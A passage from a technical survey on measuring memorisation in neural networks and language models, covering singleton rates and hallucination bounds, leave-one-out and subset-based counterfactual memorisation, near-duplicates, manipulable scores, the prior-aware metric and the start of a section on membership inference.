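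For CIFAR-10, Jiang and colleagues trained 2,000 networks at each of nine subset sizes, from 10% to 90% of the data. For ImageNet, they trained 2,000 networks on random subsets of 70%, so each picture was left out of training for about 600 networks. A picture's score is the share of the networks not trained on it that classify it correctly. Scores depend on the type of network, how it is trained, and the subset size. Most pictures score near the top when networks train on most of the data. A score therefore describes how typical an example is for a particular learner.

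A low score can also mean that an example is ambiguous or mislabelled, as many of the lowest-scoring pictures in CIFAR-10 were. As the training subsets grew, the scores of the lowest group fell below 10%, the level of random guessing. Jiang and colleagues suspect that these pictures resemble those of another class, so more data made the networks more likely to choose that class.

The consistency score is nevertheless more useful than a count for judging whether a model must have memorised an example. A high score means that a model trained only on the other data usually predicts the example correctly, even if the example has no copies.

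### Useful, useless and mislabelled singletons

Memorising a singleton whose answer can't be learned from the other data can have different consequences. A useful atypical example comes from a subpopulation that is rare but likely to appear again, with a frequency of around one in n for a dataset of n examples. A useless outlier comes from a subpopulation so rare that the model will almost certainly never encounter it again. A mislabelled singleton has the wrong answer, so memorising it may cause errors on similar cases.

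Brown, Bun and colleagues (2021), in *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?*, constructed a case in which a learner cannot tell useful singletons from useless ones. For a training set of 20 examples, half of the data comes from about 20 fairly common subpopulations, each with a probability of about 2.5%, and half from about a million extremely rare ones, each with a probability of about one in two million. On average, the training set will include about six singletons from the common group and ten from the rare group. A label from the common group would help with one in 40 future cases, while a label from the rare group would almost never help. But the learner sees each singleton's subpopulation only once, so it cannot tell which group the example came from. Feldman's argument that accurate learning requires memorising outliers depends on this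 uncertainty.

The proportion of useful singletons depends on the distribution. Brown and colleagues also consider n equally common subpopulations and a dataset of n examples. About 37% of the examples are then singletons, and all of them are useful.

Wrong labels are also harder to detect on rare examples. If a mislabelled picture has many correctly labelled neighbours, they reveal the error, and Feldman notes that memorising the label is then unnecessary and can be harmful. A mislabelled singleton has no such neighbours, so nothing else in the training data shows that its label is wrong, though a person could check it or a second example from the same subpopulation might later contradict it.

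Atypical and noisy examples can have the same near-zero training loss and high memorisation score. Li and colleagues criticise earlier work for treating the two alike, since privacy methods that stop a model from memorising noise also make it lose valid rare cases.

### The Good-Turing estimate

The share of singletons in a sample estimates the probability that the next draw will be of a kind not yet in the sample. Statisticians call this the Good-Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953.

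Suppose a birdwatcher records ten sightings: four sparrows, three robins, a wren, a heron and a kingfisher. Three of the ten sightings are singletons, meaning species seen only once, so the estimated chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is 3/10.

The reasoning relies on symmetry. Imagine n + 1 draws in random order. The last draw is of a new kind exactly when its kind occurs nowhere among the other n, which makes it a singleton among the n + 1. Since every draw is equally likely to come last, the chance that the last one is new equals the expected share of singletons. In a large sample, one draw more or less hardly changes that share, so the singletons among the first n give nearly the same answer:

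probability that the next draw is new ≈ number of singletons / n

In Feldman's illustration, about 17% of the 50,000 draws are the only examples of their kind, so the next draw would have roughly a 17% chance of belonging to a kind absent from the data.

For any distribution, the error after n draws is typically on the order of 1/√n, apart from a slowly growing factor. This is about 0.3 for the birdwatcher, which makes the estimate nearly useless, but about 0.001 for a million draws. The estimate also requires independent draws from the same source, and removing duplicates breaks this condition. If the birdwatcher deleted all repeat sightings, every species would appear exactly once, and the formula would put the chance of a new species at 100%.

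### Facts that occur once

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, applied this estimate to facts in training text to study hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements by a language model. Their argument covers arbitrary facts that no rule can predict, such as what someone ate for lunch last Tuesday, but not systematic facts such as sums. They count facts by meaning, so two differently worded sentences can state the same fact, and a search for exact strings would overcount singletons.

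The argument has three steps. The singleton rate, which they call the monofact rate, estimates how much of the probability in real text belongs to true facts absent from the training data. A calibrated model, whose probabilities match the frequencies in real text on average, must assign about that much probability to statements it did not train on. It cannot tell which of those are true, and false ones vastly outnumber true ones, so nearly all of that probability goes to falsehoods. With a confidence of at least 99%,

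hallucination rate ≥ singleton rate − miscalibration − 300 × (facts / possible hallucinations) − 7/√n

where n is the number of training documents, with at most one fact in each. If half of the lunch reports in the data state a fact that occurs once, a calibrated model would hallucinate in about half of the lunch reports it writes. Titles of articles usually occur many times, so Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for a model to invent them.

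The bound needs an enormous number of possible falsehoods. Each birthday has only 364 wrong dates, so the third term alone would be 300/364, or 0.82, and the bound would say nothing about a singleton rate of 20%. Kalai and colleagues later used a different argument that handles such cases better. They turned a language model into a classifier that accepts a statement as valid if the model gives it more than a certain probability. They then proved that

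error rate of the model ≥ 2 × error rate of the classifier − (valid statements / errors) − miscalibration

For birthdays, there are more than 100 possible errors for every valid statement. No classifier can recognise a correct birthday that was absent from its training data, so the model must make errors too. According to "Why Language Models Hallucinate", if 20% of birthday facts occur exactly once in the training data, we should expect a model to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts after its initial training. The paper's analysis also covers questions from users and answers such as "I don't know". Later training can reduce the rate, but often makes the model less well calibrated.

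These results are lower bounds under idealised conditions, including error-free training text. *Innovation* (2026) points out that the 2023 bound becomes uninformative for a large enough body of text unless one assumes that all unseen facts have the same expected probability. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) reports that the measured effects of the singleton rate and miscalibration vary considerably with the model and the data, so one cannot calculate the actual hallucination rate from the bound.

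The singleton rate is a property of the training data, so it does not measure what a model has memorised. It would be the same for a model that had memorised every birthday in its training text and for one that had memorised none. It predicts errors on facts that are missing from the data, which a model cannot have memorised. For arbitrary facts, it does indicate how many a model could have learned only from a single mention.

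Many facts are neither fully arbitrary nor fully systematic. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, studied scientific facts, where known results make some unseen statements more plausible than others. They proved that the singleton rate then also limits how often a model makes true statements that were absent from its training data, which they call discoveries. Let α and β be the lowest and highest probabilities that a plausible candidate is true, and let ρ be the share of the model's probability for unseen statements that goes to implausible ones. If the model is well calibrated and the dataset is large,

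α × (1 − ρ) × singleton rate ≤ expected discovery rate ≤ β × singleton rate

The discovery rate would be between 1% and 6% if the singleton rate were 20%, candidates were 10% to 30% likely to be true, and half of the unseen probability were on implausible statements. If every candidate has a 20% chance of being true, the model will also produce four false candidates for each true one.

Uzunoglu and colleagues tested this by training language models on datasets with different singleton rates. In one task, the models proposed chemical formulas with given properties. In the other, they proposed changes to DNA that would produce a given pattern of gene regulation. The researchers counted a proposal as a discovery if it exactly matched a result published after the models' original training data ended. Higher singleton rates consistently led to more discoveries in two families of models, and differences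 in data diversity did not explain the effect. The effect weakened when repeated training made the models less well calibrated.

The models could produce some correct formulas without having trained on them, so a model did not necessarily have to memorise a formula that occurs once in the training data, as it would have to memorise a birthday.

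## Testing for memorisation by retraining without the example

Leave-one-out retraining directly tests whether a model needed an example. Researchers train the model again without that example, then measure the retrained model's loss on it, called the counterfactual loss.

### The cost of leaving out one example

One retrained model is rarely enough, because training is partly random. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) note in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* that this randomness usually hides the effect of a single example in a comparison of just two runs. Feldman and Zhang calculate that estimating one memorisation score with a standard deviation of σ takes on the order of 1/σ² runs. For a standard deviation of 0.1, that is about 100 runs per example, or 5 million for a dataset of 50,000. Their CIFAR-100 networks took about four hours each to train on one graphics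 processor, so the full calculation would take more than 2,000 years on that processor.

The test is practical for a few chosen examples. Kozal and colleagues retrained once for each of 150 pictures. Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, did the same for 50 passages from a collection of Wikipedia articles, using a small language model. Each passage ended in a name, and the names occur between one and about 500 times in the collection. They removed only the passage and left the name's other occurrences in place. The comparison shows whether the model had memorised the link between the passage's opening and the name, but not whether it had learned the name itself. Even this small test took 50 extra training runs for each random start.

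*Anatomy of a failure* reduces the computation needed by estimating scores only for the hardest 5% of training examples, on the grounds that these are the most likely to be memorised. This is reasonable for comparing datasets, but it assumes part of what the test is meant to show.

### Leaving out many examples at once

Feldman and Zhang found a way to estimate the scores of all examples from the same set of models:

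1. Draw a random 70% of the training examples and train a model on them.
2. Repeat this many times, with a new random subset each time.
3. For each example, separate the models that trained on it from the models that did not.
4. Take the share of right answers among the models that trained on it, and subtract the share among the models that did not.

Every model provides evidence about every example, so the number of runs needed depends on the precision required, not on the size of the dataset.

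Suppose we train ten models, each on a random 70% of a dataset that contains the penguin and the finch from the earlier example. The results are invented.

| Model | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the penguin | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | no |
| Penguin labelled correctly | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | no |
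| Trained on the finch | yes | no | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Finch labelled correctly | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |

All seven models trained on the penguin label it correctly, and none of the other three do, so its estimated score is 7/7 − 0/3 = 1. The finch's estimate is 7/7 − 2/3 = 0.33, which is much too high if models trained without the finch get it right 97% of the time, as in the earlier example. With only three such models, there is a 9% chance that at least one gets it wrong, and each mistake raises the estimate by 0.33.

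More runs reduce this noise. Feldman and Zhang proved that for t runs

expected squared error ≤ 1/(pt) + 1/((1 − p)t) + e^(−pt/16)/2

where p is the share of examples in each subset or the share left out, whichever is smaller. With 70% subsets, p is 0.3, and 4,000 runs give a typical error of at most 0.035. The actual error is usually smaller, because the proof makes pessimistic assumptions.

The estimate differs from the leave-one-out score because it uses models trained without 30% of the data. Suppose a dataset contains two almost identical photographs, and a model labels both correctly if it trains on either one. Removing one photograph from the full dataset changes nothing, so both have a leave-one-out score of 0. In the random subsets, a model that lacks one photograph also lacks the other about 30% of the time and then gets both wrong, so the estimated score is about 0.3. Larger subsets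 would bring the estimate closer to the leave-one-out score but would leave fewer models that had not trained on a given example. Feldman and Zhang chose 70% as a compromise.

### Results for image classifiers

Feldman and Zhang trained 4,000 networks each for MNIST and CIFAR-100 and 2,000 for ImageNet. Going by their reported training times, the ImageNet networks alone needed roughly 800,000 hours of processor time.

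About 32% of the ImageNet pictures had an estimated score of at least 0.3. On CIFAR-100, 36% scored at least 0.25, while MNIST contained few memorised digits. Pictures that scored near 0 looked typical of their class, while those near 1 were unusual, ambiguous or mislabelled. Memorisation was common, but for most ImageNet pictures the networks' success depended little or only partly on having trained on that picture.

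Removing the 32% of training pictures with the highest memorisation scores lowered ImageNet test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for a random 32%. Feldman and Zhang explain that most randomly chosen pictures are easy, so the network can do without them. The memorised group also includes mislabelled pictures, whose removal should if anything raise accuracy, so the useful pictures in it probably contributed more than 3.4 points.

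The same networks also show which test pictures a training picture helps them classify. Its influence on a test picture is the chance that networks trained with it classify the test picture correctly, minus the chance for networks trained without it. Feldman and Zhang looked for pairs of training and test pictures from the same class in which the training picture had a memorisation score of at least 0.25 and an influence on the test picture of at least 0.15.

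| | MNIST | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs found | 35 | 1,015 | 1,641 |
| Different test pictures in these pairs | 33 | 888 | 1,462 |
| Share of the test set | 0.33% | 8.88% | 2.92% |
| Test pictures helped by only one training picture | 31 | 774 | 1,298 |

CIFAR-100 has five million possible same-class pairs, so noise alone could push some of them over the threshold. To check this, Feldman and Zhang ran the search twice with separate sets of 2,000 networks. They found 1,095 and 1,062 pairs, and about 82% of each list also appeared in the other. The number of pairs found is therefore more reliable than any particular pair.

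They then trained CIFAR-100 networks without the training pictures in these pairs. Test accuracy fell from 76.06% to 73.52%. On the 888 test pictures that the removed pictures had helped, it fell from 72.14% to 45.38%, which accounts for 2.38 of the 2.54 points lost overall. Memorising the removed pictures had helped with those 888 test pictures and made almost no difference to the rest.

Some of this benefit comes from how the datasets were assembled. Influences above 0.4 almost always involved near-duplicates or photographs from the same series, and a network would gain less from memorising such pictures if the test data came from a different source. But more than 80% of the influences were below 0.4, and most of these were between unrelated photographs of similar-looking subjects.

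### Why retraining only the last layer fails

A faster version of the test keeps most of a trained network and retrains only its last layer, which turns the network's internal features into a label. Feldman and Zhang trained one network on the full CIFAR-100 dataset, recorded its features for every picture, and then trained 4,000 new last layers on random 70% subsets. Each run was 720 times faster than training a whole network.

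Retraining only the last layer missed nearly all the memorisation. Only 38 pictures had a memorisation score of at least 0.25, compared with 18,099 when Feldman and Zhang retrained the whole network. The features came from a network trained on every picture, so they already contained what it had learned from the pictures left out of the retraining. Test accuracy shows this too. The new last layers reached 75.8%, almost the same as the original network's 75.9%, whereas whole networks trained on 70% of the data reached only 72.3%.

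Feldman and Zhang conclude that most memorisation takes place in the features rather than the last layer. A comparison model must therefore not have trained on the example at any stage. If a language model was originally trained on a document, leaving that document out of fine-tuning (further training on a smaller dataset) does not show what the model would have predicted without training on it.

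### Counterfactual memorisation in language models

Zhang and colleagues adapted the method to text. They define the counterfactual memorisation of a document x as

mem(x) = E[M(A(S), x)], for subsets S that contain x, − E[M(A(S), x)], for subsets S that do not

where A is the training procedure, S is a random subset of the data, M measures how well a model does on x, and E is the average over subsets and training runs. For M they used the share of tokens that the model predicts correctly when given the true preceding text. A score of 0.3 means that training on the document lets a model predict 30 more tokens in every hundred.

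They took about two million documents from each of three collections: news articles, general web pages and Wikipedia. For each collection they trained 400 models of about 112 million parameters on random 25% subsets, so about 100 models had trained on a given document and 300 had not. When they ranked documents using separate groups of 96 models, the rankings were nearly the same.

Text in unusual formats had the highest scores. In the news collection, an article in capital letters scored 0.65 and a soup recipe scored 0.58. Reports of particular events, such as an article about a suspended Texas student (0.28), tended to come next. Automated articles about stock options, which repeat a template and change only the company and prices, scored about 0.04.

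A low score can also mean that the model never learned the document. Some badly formatted or foreign-language texts scored low because even the models that had trained on them predicted them poorly. Training loss separates these texts from documents that score low because the model can predict them well without training on them. It is high for the first group and low for the second.

On average, the models predicted between 44% and 66% of training tokens correctly, depending on the collection, and their accuracy was about 16 or 17 percentage points lower on held-out documents. By Feldman's relation, the average memorisation score was therefore about 0.16, so a document can have a considerable score while its training loss is well above zero.

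Long training raised the scores. Each model trained on its data for 60 passes, but accuracy on held-out text began to fall after about five. Some of the measured memorisation may come from models getting worse at documents they had not trained on. A stricter measure, called contextual memorisation, avoids this problem by using the models' best performance on such documents at any point in training.

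The comparison can also use loss in place of accuracy. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* mostly treats low training loss as memorisation, but it also reports this comparison for the training examples that contain a rare digit, using 100 models each trained on a random 80% of 40,000 examples. Leaving out such an example raised the loss on it by 2.41 on average, and all the highly memorised examples occurred only once. This supports the paper's reading of its low losses, at least for the group as a whole. But the increases had a standard deviation of 7.54 and a maximum of 80.38, so a few very large values may account for much of the average. Accuracy-based scores avoid this problem because they can't exceed 1.

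### An estimate from two models

*TRAP* describes a version that needs only two models. The researchers split a collection of records at random into two halves, so that each person's private details are in only one half, and train a model on each half in the same way. For a record in one half, the model trained on that half is the target and the other is the reference. The target reference advantage is

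TRA(x) = average over the chosen tokens of [ln p_target(token) − ln p_reference(token)]

The advantage is the reference model's loss on those tokens minus the target model's loss. In the earlier example of an email with a phone number, the advantage on the digits would be 2.29 nats if the target model had memorised the number and the reference model could only guess. The advantage would be close to zero on the email's standard phrases, since both models would have learned them.

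Averaged over random splits and training runs, the advantage equals counterfactual memorisation, measured in log-probability, for models trained on half of the data. A single pair of models therefore gives an unbiased but noisy estimate, because it depends on one split and on the randomness of two training runs. The method is better suited to comparing groups of records or training methods than to determining whether a model memorised one particular record.

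One experiment in *TRAP* separates rarity from the need to memorise. The researchers wrote files about fictional job applicants and trained models to give each applicant's portal number. A hidden rule with five levels of difficulty determined the number from details in the file. The files were otherwise identical at every level. To test for memorisation, the researchers withheld the file and gave the models only the applicant's name and application number.

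At the easiest level, the models learned the rule within a few passes. They had memorised almost nothing at the point of lowest held-out loss, judging by an average of several measures, including the target reference advantage. At the harder levels, the models could not find the rule and memorised more of the numbers. How much they memorised thus depended on whether they could learn the rule from the other files.

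### Similar examples that remain in the data

Retraining without one example can mislead if near-duplicates remain in the dataset. Each version may have a low memorisation score, even though the model can reproduce the text only because it trained on those versions. In the news collection used by Zhang and colleagues, about 38,000 of two million documents had at least one near-duplicate. Among these, documents with more near-duplicates tended to have lower scores (correlation −0.39).

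Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*, measured how serious this problem can be. They started with 1,000 unique question-answer pairs, then took 100 further pairs and made four near-duplicates of each by changing one random token in the answer. They fine-tuned 1,000 copies of a 1.3-billion-parameter language model on random halves of this data. They also fine-tuned a model on all the data, asked it the questions, and compared its answers with the originals using BLEU, a measure of overlap between texts that runs from 0 to 1.

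| Average result | Unique records | Records with near-duplicates |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction in loss from training on the record itself | 1.410 | 0.495 |
| Overlap between generated and true answer (BLEU) | 0.070 | 0.363 |
| Largest influence of any record, divided by the next largest | 9.1 | 1.3 |

Records with near-duplicates had about a third as much counterfactual memorisation as records without them, yet the model reproduced their answers far more closely. A low counterfactual memorisation score is therefore poor evidence that the model will not disclose a text.

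A possible remedy for the problem in the last row is to compare how much training on different records reduces the loss on the record being tested. Training on a unique record reduces its loss far more than training on any other record does, but if the record has near-duplicates, training on any of several records reduces its loss by similar amounts. Meeus and colleagues used the ratio of the record's own effect to the largest effect of any other record to find near-duplicates in CIFAR-10. In the clearest case, training on a picture reduced the loss on that picture by 0.6680, and training on a second, very similar picture reduced it by 0.6681.

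Becker and colleagues argue more generally that the memorisation score measures how well a network generalises from the other data to the example, so two similar pictures can both score low even if the network has memorised both. Their own measure is how often a second output can predict a random label for the picture from the network's features. On CIFAR-100, its correlation with the memorisation scores was only 0.08. Repeated runs of their measure correlated at about 0.9, so noise does not explain the disagreement.

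Random labels show whether a network's features identify individual pictures, while the memorisation score shows whether the network needed to train on a picture to label it correctly. A network can retain details of a picture that it would have classified correctly without training on it. Treating near-zero loss on a rare example as evidence of memorisation assumes that the network needed that example, so the memorisation score is the more relevant measure, provided that one also checks for similar examples.

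One way to deal with similar examples is to remove them as a group. Retraining without a few chosen examples shows the effect of those examples alone, and the new model may still predict them correctly from similar ones. Retraining without any example of that kind shows what the model learned from the whole group. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026) draw this distinction in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* when discussing how to delete data from trained models.

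For a passage with four near-copies, removing all five versions is clearly the better test. It is harder to say how many related examples to remove in general. A network retrained without any photographs of birds would fail on all birds, but nobody would conclude that the original network had memorised each one. Removing more related examples gradually turns a test of memorisation into a test of ordinary learning. Anyone claiming that a model memorised something therefore needs to specify what the comparison model did not train on.

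### Dependence on the training method

A memorisation score describes a training procedure applied to a dataset, so it can change when either does. Feldman and Zhang found that different types of network with similar accuracy gave similar scores on CIFAR-100. But in *Efficiently Attacking Memorization Scores*, the average score of ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures was 0.23 for one common type of network, 0.16 for another and about 0.10 for a third.

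In the experiments in *TRAP*, memorisation also increased with the number of passes through the training data, levelling off at about ten times the number that gave the lowest held-out loss. Models with the same training loss could differ in how much they had memorised. Those trained with larger update steps memorised more, although the difference was smaller when measured by the target reference advantage.

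The other training examples can affect memorisation even if they contain no information about the answer. *TRAP* added a few applicants with random favourite numbers to 2,000 ordinary applicant files. When the added files made up 1% of the data, the models memorised the random numbers far more strongly than when they trained on those few files alone. The ordinary files kept improving the overall held-out loss, so training continued for longer, and each extra pass gave the models another chance to memorise the numbers.

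### Scores that people can manipulate

Some researchers propose pricing training data by its memorisation scores, because highly memorised examples can have a large effect on a model. Such pricing would give sellers a reason to raise the scores. *Efficiently Attacking Memorization Scores* describes a simple way to do so. A seller treats a picture's pixel values as a matrix, replaces them with the matrix's pseudoinverse (a generalised form of the inverse), and keeps the original label. The result looks like noise and resembles nothing else in the dataset. The seller does not need to know how the buyer trains the model or calculates the scores.

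The researchers tested this using 100 models for each estimate. For one type of network, altering ten pictures raised their average score by 0.62 on MNIST, where ordinary digits scored 0.01, and by 0.43 on CIFAR-10. Altering 1,000 pictures raised the average less, by 0.20 on MNIST and 0.09 on CIFAR-10. Test accuracy did not fall significantly, so a buyer who checked only the model's performance would be unlikely to notice the alterations.

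The high scores are accurate because a network cannot guess the label of an altered picture from ordinary ones, so it memorises the picture. But a memorised example is not necessarily valuable. The findings of Meeus and colleagues suggest that someone could also manipulate scores downwards, since adding near-duplicates of a record would lower its score while making the record easier to extract from the model.

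## Telling memorised text from text the model could have predicted

Retraining a large language model with one text left out is rarely practical, so researchers often count a text as memorised if its training loss is below a fixed threshold. Because some texts are much easier to predict than others, this rule wrongly includes some predictable texts that the model hasn't memorised and misses some hard-to-predict texts that it has.

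Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models*, give the example of a model that counts from 1 to 1,000. Its loss on that text would be close to zero, but it could have learned to count from other texts. A loss threshold near zero can also miss memorised text. Suppose a random ten-digit code appears in the training data, and the loss on each digit falls from 2.30 nats, the level of guessing, to 1 nat. The loss is still too high to meet the threshold, but the probability of the full code has risen from one in ten billion to about one in 22,000, and only training on the code could have caused that.

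Ghosh and colleagues compare this to an English speaker and a German speaker who learn the same German paragraph by heart. The German speaker has less to memorise because they could have guessed many of the words from the rest of the sentence. By the same reasoning, the threshold for a text should depend on how well a model could predict it without training on it.

### Three measures of memorisation

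Let L_in(e) be the training loss on a text after pass e through the data, and let L_out(e) be its counterfactual loss after the same pass. Ghosh and colleagues compare three measures:

recollection-based memorisation = 1 if L_in(e) < τ, otherwise 0

counterfactual memorisation = (L_out(e) − L_in(e)) / L_out(e)

contextual memorisation = (min L_out − L_in(e)) / min L_out

Here τ is a threshold the researcher chooses, and min L_out is the lowest value L_out reaches in any pass. A negative score counts as zero.

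Contextual memorisation uses the minimum so that a text's score does not rise just because the model overfits to other texts. The invented figures below show how the three measures can differ for the same text.

| Pass | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L_in | 1.50 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| L_out | 1.50 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 1.10 |
| Recollection-based, τ = 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
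| Counterfactual | 0 | 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 0.97 |
| Contextual | 0 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.58 | 0.83 | 0.95 |

Since the minimum of L_out can't exceed its current value, contextual memorisation never begins before counterfactual memorisation and never scores higher. The fixed threshold could flag the text earlier or later than the other two, depending on τ.

Both scores are relative to the loss without the text, so they can be large even when the difference in loss is tiny. In the earlier example, the finch photograph had a training loss of 0.01 nats and a counterfactual loss of 0.03. Its relative score would be 0.67, although training on it raised the probability of the right answer by only two percentage points. These scores are therefore best read together with the losses.

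### An experiment with artificial languages

To compare the measures, Ghosh and colleagues generated strings of digits from artificial grammars. A grammar starts with one symbol and repeatedly replaces symbols with others until only digits remain. In the two grammars described here, each replacement is a random choice between two rules. For example, one symbol becomes either 3 1 2 or 1 2 3. The two rules each have a probability of 0.5 in the high-entropy language, but 0.95 and 0.05 in the low-entropy language, so some of its strings occur far more often than others.

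The main experiments fine-tuned Mistral-7B, an open language model with about seven billion parameters, for 50 passes on up to 1,024 strings. Because the languages were artificial, the researchers knew the exact rules and could be confident that the model had not learned the strings in its original training.

They chose three strings from the low-entropy language, one frequent, one less frequent and one rare. For each string, they trained one model with it and one without it. With a loss threshold of 0.2 nats, the frequent string counted as memorised at pass 6, the less frequent one at pass 10 and the rare one at pass 12. The counterfactual and contextual measures reversed this order.

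The reversal occurs because a frequent string shares more rules with the other strings. A model that never trains on the string can still learn to predict it well, so the training loss on the string has to drop further before it falls below that model's loss. The exact order depends on the language. In a second language, two of the strings first counted as counterfactually memorised at the same pass.

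The same threshold also gave misleading comparisons between languages. At the pass with the lowest held-out loss, it indicated no memorisation in the high-entropy language and nearly total memorisation in the low-entropy one. By the other two measures, the models had memorised nearly every string in the high-entropy language but only some in the low-entropy one.

Each string in these grammars has 72 digits and results from 36 choices between two rules. If the two rules are equally likely, each choice adds 0.69 nats of unavoidable uncertainty, so even a model that knew the grammar perfectly would average a loss of 0.35 nats per digit on new strings. In the low-entropy language, where the probabilities are 0.95 and 0.05, the average would be 0.10 nats. A threshold of 0.2 falls between these averages, so a model could get below it in the low-entropy language by learning the grammar alone.

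As the number of training strings grew from 16 to 1,024, the models predicted new strings better, and counterfactual and contextual memorisation fell. But more strings dropped below the fixed threshold, so someone relying on it would have concluded that the models were memorising more when they were learning the language better. In tests on English, German, Chinese, Swahili and Bengali text, the measures again gave different points at which memorisation began.

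### Estimating the comparison without retraining

Measuring contextual memorisation exactly requires retraining the model without each string, so Ghosh and colleagues mostly used an approximation. Their comparison value for each string was the lowest loss on a held-out string that was equally frequent in the language. They checked this against real retraining for three models, three languages and four training set sizes. The approximate values were close to the true ones, though the relative errors were larger when the true loss was small.

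The approximation assumes that equally frequent strings are equally easy to learn, which Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge may not hold. The problem is serious for rare text, because a birthday and a sum can both occur once, yet a model could predict the sum without memorising it. If every text that occurs once gets the same comparison value, the method amounts to a fixed threshold on training loss, which it was meant to replace.

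Another shortcut is to test the passages on a model trained on a different dataset. Ghosh and colleagues tested OLMo-1B on 10,000 passages that other researchers had counted as memorised by Pythia-1B, an open language model. OLMo-1B predicted at least 90% of the tokens correctly in 52% of the passages, and did at least as well as Pythia-1B in 39%.

Many of the passages were lists of consecutive dates or numbered variables, which a model could continue without having trained on them. Others were software licences and a well-known passage from the Bible. Ghosh and colleagues treat OLMo-1B's success as a sign that the passages are predictable. But OLMo-1B's training data probably also contained the licences and the Bible passage, so both models may have memorised them. The comparison is more informative for rare text, which is less likely to occur in both models' training data.

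### Completing text that was absent from training

Many researchers test for memorisation by giving a model the first part of a training passage and checking whether it produces the rest word for word. A model can pass this test on text it did not train on, so a long exact match is weaker evidence of memorisation than it seems, even though a model is very unlikely to produce one by chance.

*Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* describes an experiment with models trained on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web text. The researchers looked for documents whose first 25 tokens led a model to produce the next 25 exactly. For a model with 1.6 billion parameters, they found about 152,000 such documents. They then deleted every exact copy of these 50-token passages and retrained the model from scratch. Across several model sizes, the retrained models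 still completed up to 40% of the deleted passages.

Near-duplicates were the main explanation. The researchers randomly chose a few of the passages that the new model could still complete, searched the training data, and found near-duplicates of each. A model trained without any stretch of text that shared five consecutive tokens with a passage completed only about 1% of the passages. Those it could still complete tended to follow simple patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals.

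Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, repeated the test with exact deletion as one of ten experiments in a single training run. They selected 1,000 passages that an existing model with about 1.5 billion parameters could complete. They then replaced all training sequences that contained exact copies of those passages and trained a new version of the model on 210 billion tokens. They checked that none of the other nine experiments put the passages back. The new model completed 74.4% of the passages.

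Bordt and Pawelczyk found that many of the passages the existing model could complete were licences or other standard text, such as an advertisement for a genealogy website. Such text usually exists in many slightly different versions, which may explain the high share. Neither 40% nor 74.4% is an estimate for rare text, because both experiments started with passages a model could already complete.

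*Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* also reports a more extreme experiment. The researchers fine-tuned models on recent texts of about 1,000 characters, using up to 2,000 altered copies of each. In one version, they replaced about half of the tokens in every copy with random ones, at different positions each time. Even a model with 0.5 billion parameters could then reproduce an original text exactly. A search of the fine-tuning data for long passages matching that text would have found none, although the model had clearly learned the text from that data.

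A model can complete a passage exactly without near-zero loss, just as it can classify an example correctly without it. If the model gives each of 25 tokens a probability of 0.6 and always picks the most likely token, it completes the passage exactly, even though its loss is 0.51 nats per token.

### The prior-aware metric

Tiwari and colleagues propose a test that requires no retraining and no search of the training data for copies. It divides a passage into an opening p and an ending s, then compares two probabilities from the same model:

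prior-aware ratio = P(s | p) / P(s)

P(s | p) is the probability of the ending after its own opening. P(s) is its average probability after openings drawn at random from the training data, which Tiwari and colleagues estimated from 5,000 openings at a time. A model may continue "The murder was committed by" with "John Doe" because "John Doe" is a common placeholder name. In that case, the model would also give the name a relatively high probability after other openings, so the ratio of P(s | p) to P(s) would be low.

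A passage counts as memorised if P(s | p) and the ratio each exceed a threshold. For endings of 50 tokens, Tiwari and colleagues required P(s | p) to be above 0.0001, which corresponds to an average loss below 0.18 nats per token. For names of four tokens, they required it to be above 0.01, or an average loss below 1.15 nats per token. They set the threshold for the ratio separately for each model, using the model's average ratio on endings known to be easy to predict.

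They found a correlation of 0.71 between the logarithm of the ratio and the counterfactual memorisation scores for the 50 Wikipedia passages described in the previous section. They then applied the test to two families of larger models, LLaMA and OPT. Between 55% and 90% of the passages that would have counted as memorised under the probability threshold alone failed the ratio test.

Among 1,000 passages that each occur only once in the training data, about 40% of those with a high enough P(s | p) failed the ratio test. By this measure, a passage that occurs only once can be easy to extract without being memorised.

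However, the ratio detects only endings that are common in general, not those that follow from their opening by a rule. After a list of consecutive numbers that stops at 7,340, a model will give "7,341, 7,342, 7,343" a probability close to 1. That ending is extremely unlikely after a random opening, so the ratio is huge even though the model is only counting. The same would happen with the 31-digit value of 2 to the power of 100 if a model could calculate it. A high ratio therefore does not prove that a model memorised a passage, although a low one is a reason to doubt that it did.

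Training on a passage can also raise P(s), because the model becomes more likely to produce the ending after any opening. Tiwari and colleagues suggest that this is why the ratio levels off for the most strongly memorised passages. They recommend using the ratio to rank passages, but not to replace the counterfactual score.

### Membership inference

Membership inference means guessing whether an example was in a model's training data, usually from the model's loss on it. Researchers call these methods attacks because a correct guess can reveal private information, such as that someone's record was in a hospital's dataset. In 2018, Yeom and colleagues published an early attack that classifies an example as training data if its loss is below a single threshold. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) notes that this produces many false positives,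 since some examples are easy for any model to predict.

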